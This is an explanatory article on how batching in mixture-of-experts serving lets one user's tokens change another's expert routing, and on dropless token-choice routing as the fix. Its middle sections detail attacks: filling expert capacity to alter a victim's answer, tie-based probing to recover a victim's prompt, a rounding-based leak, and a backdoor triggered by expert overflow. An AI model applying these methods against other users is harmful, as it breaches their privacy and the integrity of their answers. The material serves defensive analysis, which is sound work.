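# Keeping expert routing independent of other users' requests in mixture-of-experts inference

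## How requests served together compete for experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that runs only a small part of itself on each piece of input. Several well-known open language models have this design, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. Companies that serve such models usually group requests from different users into a batch, which the hardware processes in a single pass. In some MoE systems, each part of the network accepts only a limited amount of text per pass. One user's text can then change which parts process another user's text, and so change the answer the other user receives.

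### The layer, the router and the batch

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer uses attention to mix in information from earlier tokens of the same text, then processes each token separately with a feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that single feed-forward network with n parallel ones, called experts.

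Which experts run depends on the router, a small network that scores every expert for every token. It typically multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix and rescales the n results so that they are positive and sum to one. The layer runs the k experts with the highest scores, weights each output by its score and adds the outputs together:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is its weight, and the sum covers only the k selected experts. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls this top-k selection the de facto strategy in modern language models. The layer then adds y to the vector that came in. This bypass, called the residual connection, lets a token that no expert processes reach the next layer unchanged.

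An MoE model can have more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with n = 8 and k = 2, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them for any one token, according to Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. But the design also makes large batches more valuable. Hardware runs efficiently when it loads a weight once and applies it to many examples, and in an MoE model each expert sees only about kb/n of a batch of b examples. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built MoE models of up to 137 billion parameters and called this the shrinking batch problem. Their remedy was to make the original batch as large as possible. An operator who serves an MoE model has the same incentive to pool requests.

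Serving has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token per step. A batch of sixteen 500-token prompts therefore gives an MoE layer 8,000 tokens in prefill and 16 in each decode step.

In a model without MoE layers, pooling requests does not affect the content of the answers, because the computations of one input cannot affect those of another (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*). Rounding is an exception, discussed below. The same is true of an MoE layer as long as every expert processes every token that the router sends it, as in Mixtral's default form. Users' requests begin to affect one another when there is a limit on how many tokens each expert can process.

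### The capacity limit

The capacity limit is the largest number of tokens that an expert accepts in one pass. For B sequences of T tokens each, the usual formula is

limit = round(k·C·B·T / n)

The router makes k·B·T assignments, so the average load per expert is k·B·T/n. Each expert's limit is that average multiplied by the capacity factor C. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021) wrote the formula in this form for an image model, and Hayes and colleagues applied it to text. For eight prompts of 12 tokens and a layer like Mixtral's (n = 8, k = 2), the average load is 24 tokens, and C = 1.6 gives a limit of 38. At C = n/k, which is 4 in this example, the limit equals the 96 tokens in the batch, and no expert can exceed it because each token goes to a given expert at most once.

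The limit grows with both B and T, so another user's long prompt raises the limit for every expert while adding tokens that compete for space. During decode, sixteen requests at n = 128 and k = 8 produce an average load of only one token per expert, so C = 1 leaves each expert room for a single token. Each request has only one token in the pass, so all the competition is between users.

The limit on each expert's load comes from training. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a translation model with 600 billion parameters that Google trained on 2,048 chips. With plain top-k selection, most tokens would go to a few experts, whose very large input buffers would slow training, while the other experts would learn little. GShard therefore caps the number of tokens each expert can take. It processes tokens in order and keeps a running count for each expert. If both of a token's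 chosen experts are full, the token skips the experts and passes through the residual connection. GShard also splits the training batch into groups, each with its own share of every expert's capacity, so tokens compete only within their group.

*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) adds a hardware reason for fixing each expert's capacity. Its model was designed for TPUs, Google's AI chips, which require the size of every array to be set before the program runs. The number of tokens routed to each expert varies during the run, so the program must reserve a fixed number of places for each expert in advance. A high C wastes memory and computation on empty places, while a low C drops tokens. An extra term in the training objective, the load-balancing loss, encourages even routing, which reduces overflow.

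How much overflow remains is not entirely clear. Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1% of tokens dropped. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, found some experts 20% to 40% over capacity. The first figure is a share of all tokens, while the second is the excess at particular experts. Whose token an expert skips matters a good deal in serving, but both figures come from training, where it hardly matters because the whole batch belongs to one party.

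### Four tokens and two places

Hayes and colleagues give the smallest example that shows the problem. User A's request consists of the tokens a1 and a2, and user B's consists of b1 and b2. The layer has two experts, with k = 1 and C = 1, so each expert can process at most round(1·1·2·2/2) = 2 tokens. The router scores expert 1 highest for all four tokens.

Under first-come assignment, which Hayes and colleagues call the vanilla strategy, the software goes through the batch in order. It gives a1 the first place at expert 1 and a2 the second. When it reaches b1 and b2, expert 1 is full, and it drops both. Reversing the order of the two requests reverses the outcome:

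| Order in the batch | Expert 1 processes | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | a1, a2 | b1, b2 |
| b1, b2, a1, a2 | b1, b2 | a1, a2 |

Neither user's request changes between the two cases, and expert 2 is unused in both. If A's tokens had scored higher for expert 2, B would have lost nothing in either order.

The residual connection carries a dropped token's vector forward to the next layer, so the token is not lost. But B's dropped tokens enter that layer with different vectors from those they would have had if B had been served alone. The next router may then score the experts differently, and attention spreads the change to later tokens in B's text. Some systems instead send overflow tokens to another expert that has room, but which expert processes B's tokens still depends on A.

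Being at the front of the batch fully protects a token only when k = 1. With a larger k, the vanilla strategy assigns every token's first choice across the whole batch before it assigns any second choices. Suppose that a1's second choice is expert 2, which is the first choice of both b1 and b2. They fill expert 2 before the strategy reaches a1's second choice, even though a1 is first in the batch. Hayes and colleagues, and later Yona and colleagues, exploited this kind of dependence in working attacks on versions of Mixtral that they had modified for the purpose.

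### Token choice and expert choice

The routing described so far is token choice, in which the software picks the best experts for each token. In expert choice, which Zhou and colleagues introduced, the software instead gives each expert the highest-scoring tokens in the pool, up to a fixed number.

Suppose the router's scores for expert 1 are 0.9 for a1, 0.6 for a2, 0.8 for b1 and 0.7 for b2. Each token's two scores sum to one, so the scores for expert 2 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. If each expert takes two tokens, expert 1 gets a1 and b1, and expert 2 gets a2 and b2. Both experts are fully used, but a2 ends up at the expert that suits it less because of B's scores.

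Load balance is perfect by construction, which is why expert choice appealed to people who train models. Zhou and colleagues reached the same training quality as GShard's top-2 routing in less than half the steps. The number of experts per token also becomes variable: in one of their models most tokens went to one or two experts, 23% to three or four, and about 3% to more than four. (Their capacity factor already includes k. Their value of 2 corresponds to k = 2 and C = 1 in the formula above.)

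Yona and colleagues point out that under expert choice, a token that no expert picks goes unprocessed, and for the user who sent it the result is the same as a drop. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states that expert choice drops no tokens, which is right in the sense that no expert overflows.

Expert choice has a more basic defect for ordinary chatbots, which generate text from left to right. It ranks all the tokens of a text against one another, so each token's routing depends on later tokens, which do not exist yet during generation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the method does not carry over directly to the very small batches that can occur in serving. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how best to configure experts, rejects expert choice partly because it leaks information about future tokens.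 It combines token choice with dropless routing, in which experts process every assignment whatever the load. The objection has less force for diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel.

In token choice, the router scores each token independently of other requests, which affect routing only through the limit on how many tokens each expert accepts. Removing that limit removes the dependence. In expert choice, each expert selects tokens by comparing them with others in the pool, so routing is independent of other users' requests only when the pool contains a single user's tokens.

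### Three properties that sound alike

Writers on this subject use "invariant" and "independent" for at least three different things. Each has a simple test.

| Property | Test | First come, shared limit | Highest score first, shared limit | Token choice, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-invariant | Shuffle the same batch: do all assignments stay the same? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Batch-independent | Keep one request and replace the others: do its assignments stay the same? | No | No | Yes |
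| Bitwise batch-invariant | Run the request alone and then in a batch: is every digit of its output the same? | No | No | Depends on the arithmetic |

The middle column causes confusion. Suppose that expert 1 still has two places but keeps the tokens with the highest scores instead of the earliest. With the scores above, it keeps a1 and b1 regardless of the order of the requests. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, therefore call such a rule stable, and order can matter only when scores tie exactly. But if B's request is replaced with one whose tokens score 0.5 and 0.4 for expert 1, the expert keeps a1 and a2 instead. The result for A has changed although A's request has not, so the rule is order-invariant but not batch-independent.

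Hayes and colleagues trace the vulnerability to routing that depends on order within the batch. Their later discussion implies that an order-invariant rule alone would not remove it, because any limit on an expert's places that is smaller than the number of tokens in the batch leaves room for an attack that fills them.

Bitwise batch-invariance can fail because computers round, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 or 0.1 depending on which pair the machine combines first. GPU programs split long sums differently for small and large batches because the fastest split depends on batch size. The same request can therefore yield slightly different numbers when the server is busy, even in models with no experts. This effect depends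 on the number of other requests, not their content. With most matrix multiplication libraries, a request's results stay the same when the batch is reordered but can change when it grows.

A system that passes the bitwise test will in practice also be batch-independent, since a different expert would produce different digits, but a batch-independent system may still fail the bitwise test.

### What a layer costs

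Operators put up with dependence between users because it can save time, and how much time depends on what is holding the hardware up.

The first of two simple cost models applies to expert parallelism. A large MoE model does not fit into the memory of one GPU, so operators place different experts on different GPUs. Each GPU selects the top-k experts for its own tokens, sends the tokens to the GPUs that hold those experts and receives the results back. No GPU can go on until the slowest has finished. He and colleagues accordingly take the time of the layer to be proportional to the load of the busiest expert:

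time ∝ max(N₁, …, Nₙ)

where Nᵢ is the number of tokens at expert i. Under perfectly even routing the maximum equals the average, k·B·T/n. In the worst case every token selects the same k experts, and the maximum is B·T, which is n/k times as much. Real loads can be very uneven: in OLMoE, an open model that He and colleagues ran on a question-answering dataset, the busiest expert received more than seven times the average. A capacity limit brings the maximum down to C times the average, and that is the whole case for having one at inference.

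Under the model, an expert with twice the tokens takes twice as long. *Efficient MoE Serving in the Memory-Bound Regime* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds only while the work is compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic is the bottleneck. Prefill is usually compute-bound, but decode usually isn't, because it processes so few tokens per step that the GPU spends most of its time fetching the experts' weights from memory. An expert therefore takes nearly the same time to process five tokens as one.

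For decode, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, use a second model. An expert with no tokens takes no time, and one with m tokens takes b + a·m, where b is the cost of fetching its weights and a the cost of computing one token. Summed over the layer, this gives

time = b·D + a·k·B

where D is the number of distinct experts that the batch needs. For a given batch k·B is fixed, and in the memory-bound regime b·D is by far the larger term. Time therefore follows D.

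How large is D? Under uniform routing a given token misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/n. All B tokens miss it with probability (1 − k/n)ᴮ, if they are routed independently. On average, then,

D = n(1 − (1 − k/n)ᴮ)

Qwen3 has n = 128 experts per layer and uses k = 8 for each token. Four tokens together need about 29 experts, sixteen need about 82, and 64 need about 126, nearly all of them. Uneven routing lowers these figures because the tokens share more experts. A model without experts fetches the same weights for sixteen tokens as for one, so decoding in small batches is comparatively inefficient for an MoE model. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 would need about 1,600 tokens per decode step to become compute-bound.

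An experiment by Yu and colleagues distinguishes the two models. They served Qwen3-30B with extra copies of popular experts, which raised the total number of experts by 50%, and spread the tokens evenly over the copies. At 32 requests per GPU, prefill became 17% faster, as the first model predicts. But spreading the tokens evenly also activated nearly 30% more experts in each decode step, and decode became 14% slower. Overall throughput fell by 10%. With 8 or 16 requests per GPU, however, prefill, too, could be memory-bound.

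A capacity limit that turns away a few of a busy expert's tokens saves very little time in decode, because the GPU must still fetch that expert's weights for the remaining tokens. An operator can speed up decode more by steering tokens towards experts that other requests in the batch already need, but this makes one user's routing depend on another's even when no expert is ever full.

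## What attackers sharing a batch have been shown to do

Two papers from 2024 describe attacks that exploit the dependence between users. Hayes and colleagues changed the answer a model gave to another user, and Yona and colleagues recovered another user's secret text.

### Changing another user's answer

The first attack does not work on Mixtral as released, so Hayes and colleagues limited each expert to 38 tokens per batch (C = 1.6). Each batch contained eight prompts totalling 96 tokens. The victim's prompt asked for the answer to "1+1=", and the attacker wrote the other seven prompts.

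The attacker tries to fill the experts that the victim's tokens need before the software reaches those tokens. Text that does this is hard to write by hand because the same token goes to different experts in different layers. Hayes and colleagues instead changed the attack prompts at random, ran the batch, and kept the changes that made a wrong answer more likely. The model eventually answered the victim's prompt, "1+1=", wrongly, although that prompt never changed. When they reused the attack prompts with two other victims' prompts, without a new search, the answer to one of them changed.

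The attack stopped working once C reached 2, probably because the attacker then had to send a larger share of its tokens to one expert. If the eight prompts are equally long, the attacker supplies 84 of the 96 tokens. Filling an expert with 38 places takes 45% of the attacker's tokens, whereas even routing would send it 25%. At C = 2 the expert has 48 places, and filling it takes 57%. The attack therefore failed well before C = 4, where no expert can overflow. But the failure of a random search is weak evidence that no working attack prompts exist. Random search doesn't use the model's gradients, which an attacker with a copy of the model could use to find changes worth trying. Hayes and colleagues call the work a proof of concept in a "toy experimental setting".

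### Reading another user's text

The second attack targets expert-choice routing over a pool that all users share, where batch order matters only when two scores tie exactly. Yona and colleagues found a way to create a tie that reveals whether a guess about the victim's text is right.

Suppose an expert has four places and the attacker already knows that the victim's text begins with "ca". The next character is "t", which scores 0.6 for this expert. The attacker fills three places with tokens that score above 0.9, which leaves one. The attacker also sends a probe, "ca" followed by a guess at the next character. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if the guess is "t", the probe's last token has the same vector and score as the victim's "t". The two tokens tie for the remaining place, and the software gives it to the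 one that comes first in the batch.

The attacker runs the batch twice, once with the probe ahead of the victim's text and once with it behind. If no other token scores high enough to compete, the outcomes are:

| Guess | Its score | Probe first | Victim's text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "r" | 0.7 | Expert processes the guess | Expert processes the guess |
| "n" | 0.5 | Expert skips the guess | Expert skips the guess |
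| "t" | 0.6 | Expert processes the guess | Expert skips the guess |

The order matters only if the guess is right. The attacker can see the difference in the probe's output, so they do not need to see the victim's. Once they know "cat", they go on to the next character.

In a real batch, the attacker does not know how many of the victim's remaining tokens will outrank the one under attack, so each guess has to cover several possible positions in the expert's ranking. The attacker also adds one long filler sequence, which gives every expert more places so that the experts do not drop the victim's tokens too early. The filler also brings the number of places above 32. With fewer places, the selection routine in PyTorch, the software library that Yona and colleagues used, does not break ties predictably.

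Yona and colleagues kept only the first two of Mixtral's 32 layers and replaced its router with expert choice. They rounded the router's scores to five digits to produce exact ties. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, fed to the model one character per token, and the attacker guessed only among 26 letters and the space. The attack recovered 4,833 of 4,838 characters and 996 of the 1,000 words in full. It took up to about 100 queries per character on average.

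Those queries went to the model under attack. The attacker ran far more on a local copy. A token skipped in the first layer can also change the routing in the second, so a difference in the probe's output might have nothing to do with the guess. To check, the attacker computes on the local copy what the output would be for each combination of experts that might have processed the token. D layers of N experts give 2^(DN) combinations, which is 65,536 for the two-layer model and 2²⁵⁶ for the whole of Mixtral. In the two-layer experiment, the attacker checked only the combinations close to an estimate.

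Yona and colleagues also describe a variant that takes only two queries, for an attacker who already suspects what the whole prompt is. The vector of the last token reflects all the text before it, so a tie at that token confirms the entire prompt. This variant also avoids the search over combinations, because an attacker who knows the whole batch can predict its routing. A defence that only slows down guessing a prompt character by character would not prevent this test.

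### What the attacker needs

Both experiments gave the attacker powers that an ordinary customer does not have, including control over the batch. The attacker supplied seven of the eight prompts in the first experiment and 31 of the 32 sequences in the second. In the second, the attacker also chose the order of the sequences. In a real service, the provider's scheduling software decides which requests run together.

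The attacker also needs the victim's text to be processed repeatedly. At 100 queries per character, recovering a five-letter word takes about 500 passes, each with the same secret in the batch. But a service normally runs the prefill for a prompt once.

Finally, the attacker needs detailed information about the model. The random search in the first attack needs some measure of how likely the victim's wrong answer is, either from the service or from a local copy. The second attack uses both a local copy and the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. Anyone can download an open model, but many services return only text or the probabilities of a few tokens.

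Yona and colleagues call their attack infeasible at present against real systems, and the capabilities they assume unrealistic. But they expect stronger versions, and they name steps that might lead there. Attacking the last MoE layer instead of the first might avoid the search through 2^(DN) combinations, since no later layer would complicate the output. A language model could propose likely next tokens, so that the attacker need not try all 32,000 tokens in Mixtral's vocabulary; in the experiment, the attacker had to consider only 27. Timing, or some feature of the serving software, might give an outsider influence over who shares a batch. And an attacker who could tell which of two unequal scores was higher would not need exact ties.

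Yona and colleagues tested none of these ideas. The last would be the hardest to defend against, because it would defeat any fix that dealt only with ties. The rounding in the experiment also suggests that making the arithmetic perfectly reproducible while keeping the shared pool might make the attack easier, if small numerical differences are what prevents exact ties in practice. Their first recommendation is that operators keep different users' data independent within a batch.

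### Whether the risk is practical

In the form demonstrated, neither attack threatens a typical service. There appears to be no published replication of either one, no stronger version that works through expert capacity in an unmodified language model, and no known incident. But related work from 2025 and 2026 has separately overcome several of the obstacles.

The closest successor is *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), whose team also includes Hayes. The attack exploits rounding, a step unrelated to experts. Many servers round a model's intermediate values to eight bits as it runs, to save time and memory. The rounding needs a scale, and some software computes a single scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. A victim's token can then change how the attacker's values are rounded, and so change the attacker's output. The attacker tries candidate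 tokens on a local copy of the model until one reproduces that output.

In runs that finished within four hours, Foerster and colleagues recovered at least 99.6% of the tokens in short texts. The attacker does not need to control the order of the batch. With an open model, the attacker needs only one answer generated in the same batch as the victim's, because all the guessing happens on the attacker's own machine. Foerster and colleagues also ranked guesses with a language model, which cut the average number of guesses per token from about 25,000 to between 985 and 1,343 on two small general-purpose models. Because the attack works during decode, it would expose the answer the victim receives but not the prompt.

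These tests fall short of an attack on a commercial service. The largest language model tested had 135 million parameters, and every batch held just two requests. The attack also requires outputs to match to about one part in a million, but when Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a commercial endpoint 20 times, with randomness nominally turned off, the returned probabilities varied visibly. Using a separate scale for each token, as much serving software already does, closes the channel completely. The attack does, however, undermine the claim by Yona and colleagues that in models without experts it is "essentially impossible" for one user's data to affect another's output.

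A customer who can send only ordinary requests can still affect other users on the same server. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent many overlapping requests, each valid on its own, to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open programs for serving language models. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of which the developers have confirmed. One bug caused the model to give one user a value copied from another user's request. Another made unrelated users wait more than a thousand times as long for the start of an answer. The causes were repairable faults in caching and scheduling, so the findings are not evidence about expert capacity.

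There is also an attack on unmodified MoE models, but it affects only speed. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts that repeat a single token thousands of times. The repeated tokens have nearly identical vectors, so the router sends almost all of them to the same few experts, and the other GPUs have to wait for the ones that hold those experts. On Mixtral models spread over eight GPUs, the wait for the first token of an answer grew by up to 65% when half of the prompts in a batch were attacks, and by up to 148% when all of them were. On commercial services, the prompts took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long as normal prompts of the same length, depending on the model, but that test measured only the attacker's own wait. The attack works because no limit caps the load on an expert, so it is a drawback of removing such a limit.

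Without an attacker, interference between requests seems slight. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) varied which requests ran alongside a prompt and checked whether this changed the model's refusals. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and only 22% of the requests were confirmed to have shared a batch.

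Research has shown more clearly how much an attacker could learn from expert routing than how easily they could do it. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a model to reconstruct text using only the list of experts that processed each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) used even less information to infer a prompt. They needed only the number of its tokens that went to each expert, which they inferred from traces that the computation leaves in the hardware. Their attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, which is a much stronger requirement than sending requests. But the load on each expert also determines whether a shared capacity limit is exceeded, so an attacker who can test whether an expert is full learns something about that load. Nobody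 appears to have shown how much text could be recovered this way.

Researchers continue to exploit the capacity limit. In *Capacity Overflow*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in image models that stays dormant until a large batch overflows an expert. Some designers of routing rules also take leakage between users into account. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* cites it as one reason not to select experts across a whole batch. The paper's other two reasons do not depend on an attacker: texts of different lengths and subjects compete unfairly for experts, and batches in service do not resemble those used in training.

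## Routing each token on its own, with no shared limit

The 2024 attacks worked because tokens from different users competed for a fixed number of places at each expert. The most direct defence is to end this competition by using token choice with dropless inference, in which experts process every token assigned to them, however many there are. The choice of experts then depends only on the token's vector and the router's weights, which stay fixed while the model is in service.

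A token's vector depends on earlier tokens of the same text, through attention, but not on other requests. The vector that enters the first layer comes from the token's own request, so the choice of experts and what they add to the vector depend only on that request. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Only rounding can still make a layer's output depend on the rest of the batch.

This argument assumes nothing about the attacker, so it holds even against someone who has a copy of the model, writes every other prompt in the batch and chooses their order. If a defence merely makes an attack harder, the evidence for it is limited to the attacks people have tried so far. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction. Removing the limit, or raising it to the size of the whole batch, makes their attack fail, but they give no guarantee for their other suggestions.

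Dropping tokens also lowers quality without an attack. In *MegaBlocks*, Gale, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) trained small language models with 64 experts per layer and k = 1. At C = 1, the experts reduced the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.15 compared with a similar model without experts. When no tokens were dropped, the reduction was 0.26.

### How large a limit would have to be

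An operator could keep a fixed limit but make it large enough that no expert can exceed it. This requires C = n/k, which makes the limit equal to the number of tokens in the batch. With any smaller C, some possible batch would overflow an expert, unless rounding the limit to a whole token makes up the difference.

If the software reserves that many places at every expert, it reserves n·B·T places for k·B·T assignments, and the share in use is k/n. The waste is considerable, and it grows as models use more experts:

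| Model | Experts (n) | Experts per token (k) | C needed | Places left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8×7B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B | 128 | 8 | 16 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 128 | 4 | 32 | 97% |
| Kimi-Linear | 256 | 8 | 32 | 97% |

For a prefill of 8,000 tokens, a layer of Qwen3-30B would need 1,024,000 places for 64,000 assignments. Hardware that computes the empty places as well as the full ones would do as much arithmetic as running every expert on every token, and the purpose of an MoE model is to avoid that arithmetic.

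Hayes and colleagues therefore suggest, as one mitigation, a compromise value of C that is generous but still below n/k. Their attack failed from C = 2 upwards, which gives this some support, but even at C = 3.2 the attacker's 84 tokens exceeded every expert's capacity.

| C | Places per expert | Share of the attacker's tokens needed to fill one | Did the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 23% | Yes |
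| 1.6 | 38 | 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 48 | 57% | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | 69% | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | 92% | No |
| 4 | 96 | Impossible | No |

The attacker needs even fewer tokens if the router assigns several of the victim's tokens to the same expert. So extra room made the search harder, but overflow was still possible.

The test also didn't fully measure independence, because it recorded only whether the most likely next token changed, and a model can lose an expert's contribution and still give the same answer. In a separate experiment with only 20 places per expert, Hayes and colleagues set the search to fill one chosen expert instead of looking for a wrong answer. Within 28 rounds, it had shut out all six of the victim's tokens that would have gone to that expert. They did not repeat this version of the attack at C = 2 or above.

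Later work makes the failures at higher C less reassuring. The prompts that Huang and colleagues built to slow down servers send almost all their tokens to the same k experts, which is more concentration than filling 77 places would take. Building them requires no access to the model's weights. The method gives little control over which experts those are, so it is not a ready-made attack on a chosen victim. Generous slack reduces accidental drops in ordinary traffic and makes an attack harder, but it cannot guarantee that no tokens are dropped when C is below n/k.

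### Processing experts with different loads

Fixed limits remained in use for so long partly because of how GPUs multiply matrices. Batched matrix multiplication, the usual routine for running many experts at once, needs the same number of tokens for each expert. Software met that requirement by dropping tokens from experts that had too many and adding rows of zeros to those that had too few.

Gale and colleagues removed the requirement. Their software sorts the tokens into one group per expert and adds zeros until the size of each group is a multiple of 128. It then computes the results of all the experts as one large matrix. Each expert's results occupy a block on the diagonal, with one row per token, and everything outside the blocks is zero. The GPU divides the matrix into tiles of 128 by 128 and computes only the tiles inside the blocks, a method called block-sparse multiplication. The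 software then returns the results to the original token order and multiplies them by the router's weights.

Suppose three experts receive 300, 90 and 10 tokens, with k = 1. Fixed buffers at C = 1 would hold 133 tokens each, so the busiest expert would drop 167. Buffers large enough for the busiest expert would take 900 rows in total. The block-sparse method drops no tokens and uses 640 rows, because it rounds the groups up to 384, 128 and 128. The padding for one expert never exceeds 127 rows, however busy the others are.

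This flexibility reduces raw speed only slightly. On 18 multiplications from Gale and colleagues' training runs, with the tokens spread evenly, the block-sparse routines averaged 98.6% of the throughput of Nvidia's standard library, with a range of 91% to 104%. They compared their method with Tutel, a Microsoft library that can avoid drops by resetting C for every batch to the lowest value at which nothing overflows. Some models have needed a C as high as 11. Because Tutel pads every expert to the same size, it ran out of memory sooner and had to process 2 to 8 times fewer sequences at once. Training with the block-sparse method was 1.38 times as fast as with Tutel for the smallest model and 4.35 times as fast for the largest.

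A comparison with models that drop tokens is more relevant to whether a limit is worth having. Gale and colleagues trained token-dropping models at C = 1, 1.5 and 2, then compared the most efficient setting for each model size with dropless models. The dropless models reached the same loss 1.18 to 1.38 times as fast. This result covers only training, where dropping a token also loses a chance to learn from it, so it doesn't show that a trained model would serve requests faster without a limit.

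The block size of 128 also comes from training, where each expert typically receives thousands of tokens. In a decode step with sixteen requests, Qwen3-30B spreads 128 assignments across about 82 experts. Rounding each expert's group up to 128 rows would create about 10,500 rows. The slowdown would be proportionally smaller, because during decode the GPU mostly waits for weights to arrive from memory, but serving software still has good reason to use smaller tiles. Gale and colleagues recommend smaller tiles for small batches.

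### What open models and serving software do in 2026

Dropless token choice is now the usual way to serve an open MoE model on GPUs. Huang and colleagues examined the configurations of 139 MoE models with more than 1,000 downloads each, and 55% had Mixtral's architecture, whose default implementation sets no limit on tokens per expert. They describe inference in general as lacking explicit constraints on how evenly tokens are spread across experts. Engines such as vLLM run all the experts on a GPU in a single grouped multiplication that lets each expert process a different number of tokens, so the time depends on the total work on that GPU.

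According to DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first few layers of its V4 models pick experts without scoring tokens. They use a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the token's number in the vocabulary into a list of experts. Routing in these layers therefore depends only on the token itself, and even the preceding words make no difference. The later layers use token choice, as in DeepSeek-V3.

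DeepSeek balances these later layers mainly by adding a bias to each expert's score. During training, the bias goes up if the expert has received too few tokens and down if it has received too many. The bias affects only which experts the model selects, while the original score still sets the weight of each expert's output. Routing stays independent of other users as long as the biases are fixed after training. If an operator kept adjusting them to live traffic, one customer's requests could gradually change how everyone else's are routed.

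Engineers have also sped up inference without capping any expert's load. DeepSeek-V4 divides a layer's experts into small groups, and while a GPU computes one group, it receives the next group's tokens from other GPUs. DeepSeek measured this as 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than strong implementations that run these steps in separate GPU programs. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving engine SGLang, lists DeepSeek's combined routine among those SGLang uses for the model.

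Fixed limits persist on hardware that requires every array's size to be set in advance. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes a system, built for the neural processors in Apple's chips, that gives each expert a fixed number of places. It drops about 10% to 20% of tokens, even though 31.7% to 37.5% of what it processes is padding. Accuracy falls by only about 1%. On a personal computer, the competing tokens usually belong to one person, so the drops affect quality but not isolation. On a shared server with similar hardware, one user's tokens could cause another's to be dropped.

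### The cost of uneven load

Without a limit, the operator has to deal with whatever load the router produces. Under expert parallelism the layer waits for the busiest GPU, and there is a simple formula for how bad that can get. Suppose that G GPUs hold m experts of a layer each. A single token can send at most min(k, m) of its k assignments to any one GPU, while an even split would give each GPU 1/G of them. In the worst case, then, the busiest GPU does

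G·min(k, m) / k

times its fair share. For Qwen3-30B on 8 GPUs this is 8, and on 32 GPUs it is 16. With one expert per GPU it always equals n/k. The factor by which fixed buffers would have to be oversized thus returns as the worst load that a dropless system has to survive.

Each GPU also needs memory to receive an unusually large number of tokens. Unlike a fixed buffer, this memory takes no computing time when it is empty, but the operator cannot use it for anything else. The operator can bound it by limiting the total number of tokens in a pass instead of the number at each expert. Some requests then wait for the next pass, but those already in the batch keep the same experts.

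Real loads are well short of the worst case, though they differ a lot between models. In *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*, Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on 16 GPUs and recorded how many tokens each GPU received. They summarised these counts as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every GPU receives the same number of tokens and close to 1 when one GPU receives them all.

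| Model | Wikipedia text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.150 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.240 | 0.343 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.245 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | about 0.29 | about 0.29 |

At a coefficient of 0.105, the busiest GPU has about 30% more tokens than the average, and at 0.235 it has about twice the average. Within each model, the coefficient correlated closely with the median time that GPUs took to exchange tokens. Removing the limit therefore has a modest downside for DeepSeek-MoE-16B on ordinary text, while for Qwen3-30B the busiest GPU may have twice the work of an average one.

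Neither larger batches nor more GPUs seem to reduce the imbalance. In the two DeepSeek models, the Gini coefficient changed by no more than about 3% when the batch grew 32-fold. Ma and colleagues also found that the ratio of the busiest expert's load to the average varied by 5% or less as they spread the experts over more GPUs. This makes sense, because moving an expert to another GPU does not change which tokens are routed to it. The ratios themselves, which range from about 14 to 31, are less trustworthy than the Gini coefficients. For four of the five models, they exceed n/k, the highest possible value given the expert counts that the paper lists.

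DeepSeek-MoE-16B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have the same number of experts and the same k, and differ mainly in their attention. When Ma and colleagues swapped the two models' routers, the imbalance stayed with the rest of the model and did not move with the router. An operator is therefore unlikely to fix the imbalance by replacing a model's router. However, these measurements come from training software, not a serving engine, and they leave out models balanced the way DeepSeek-V3 and V4 are.

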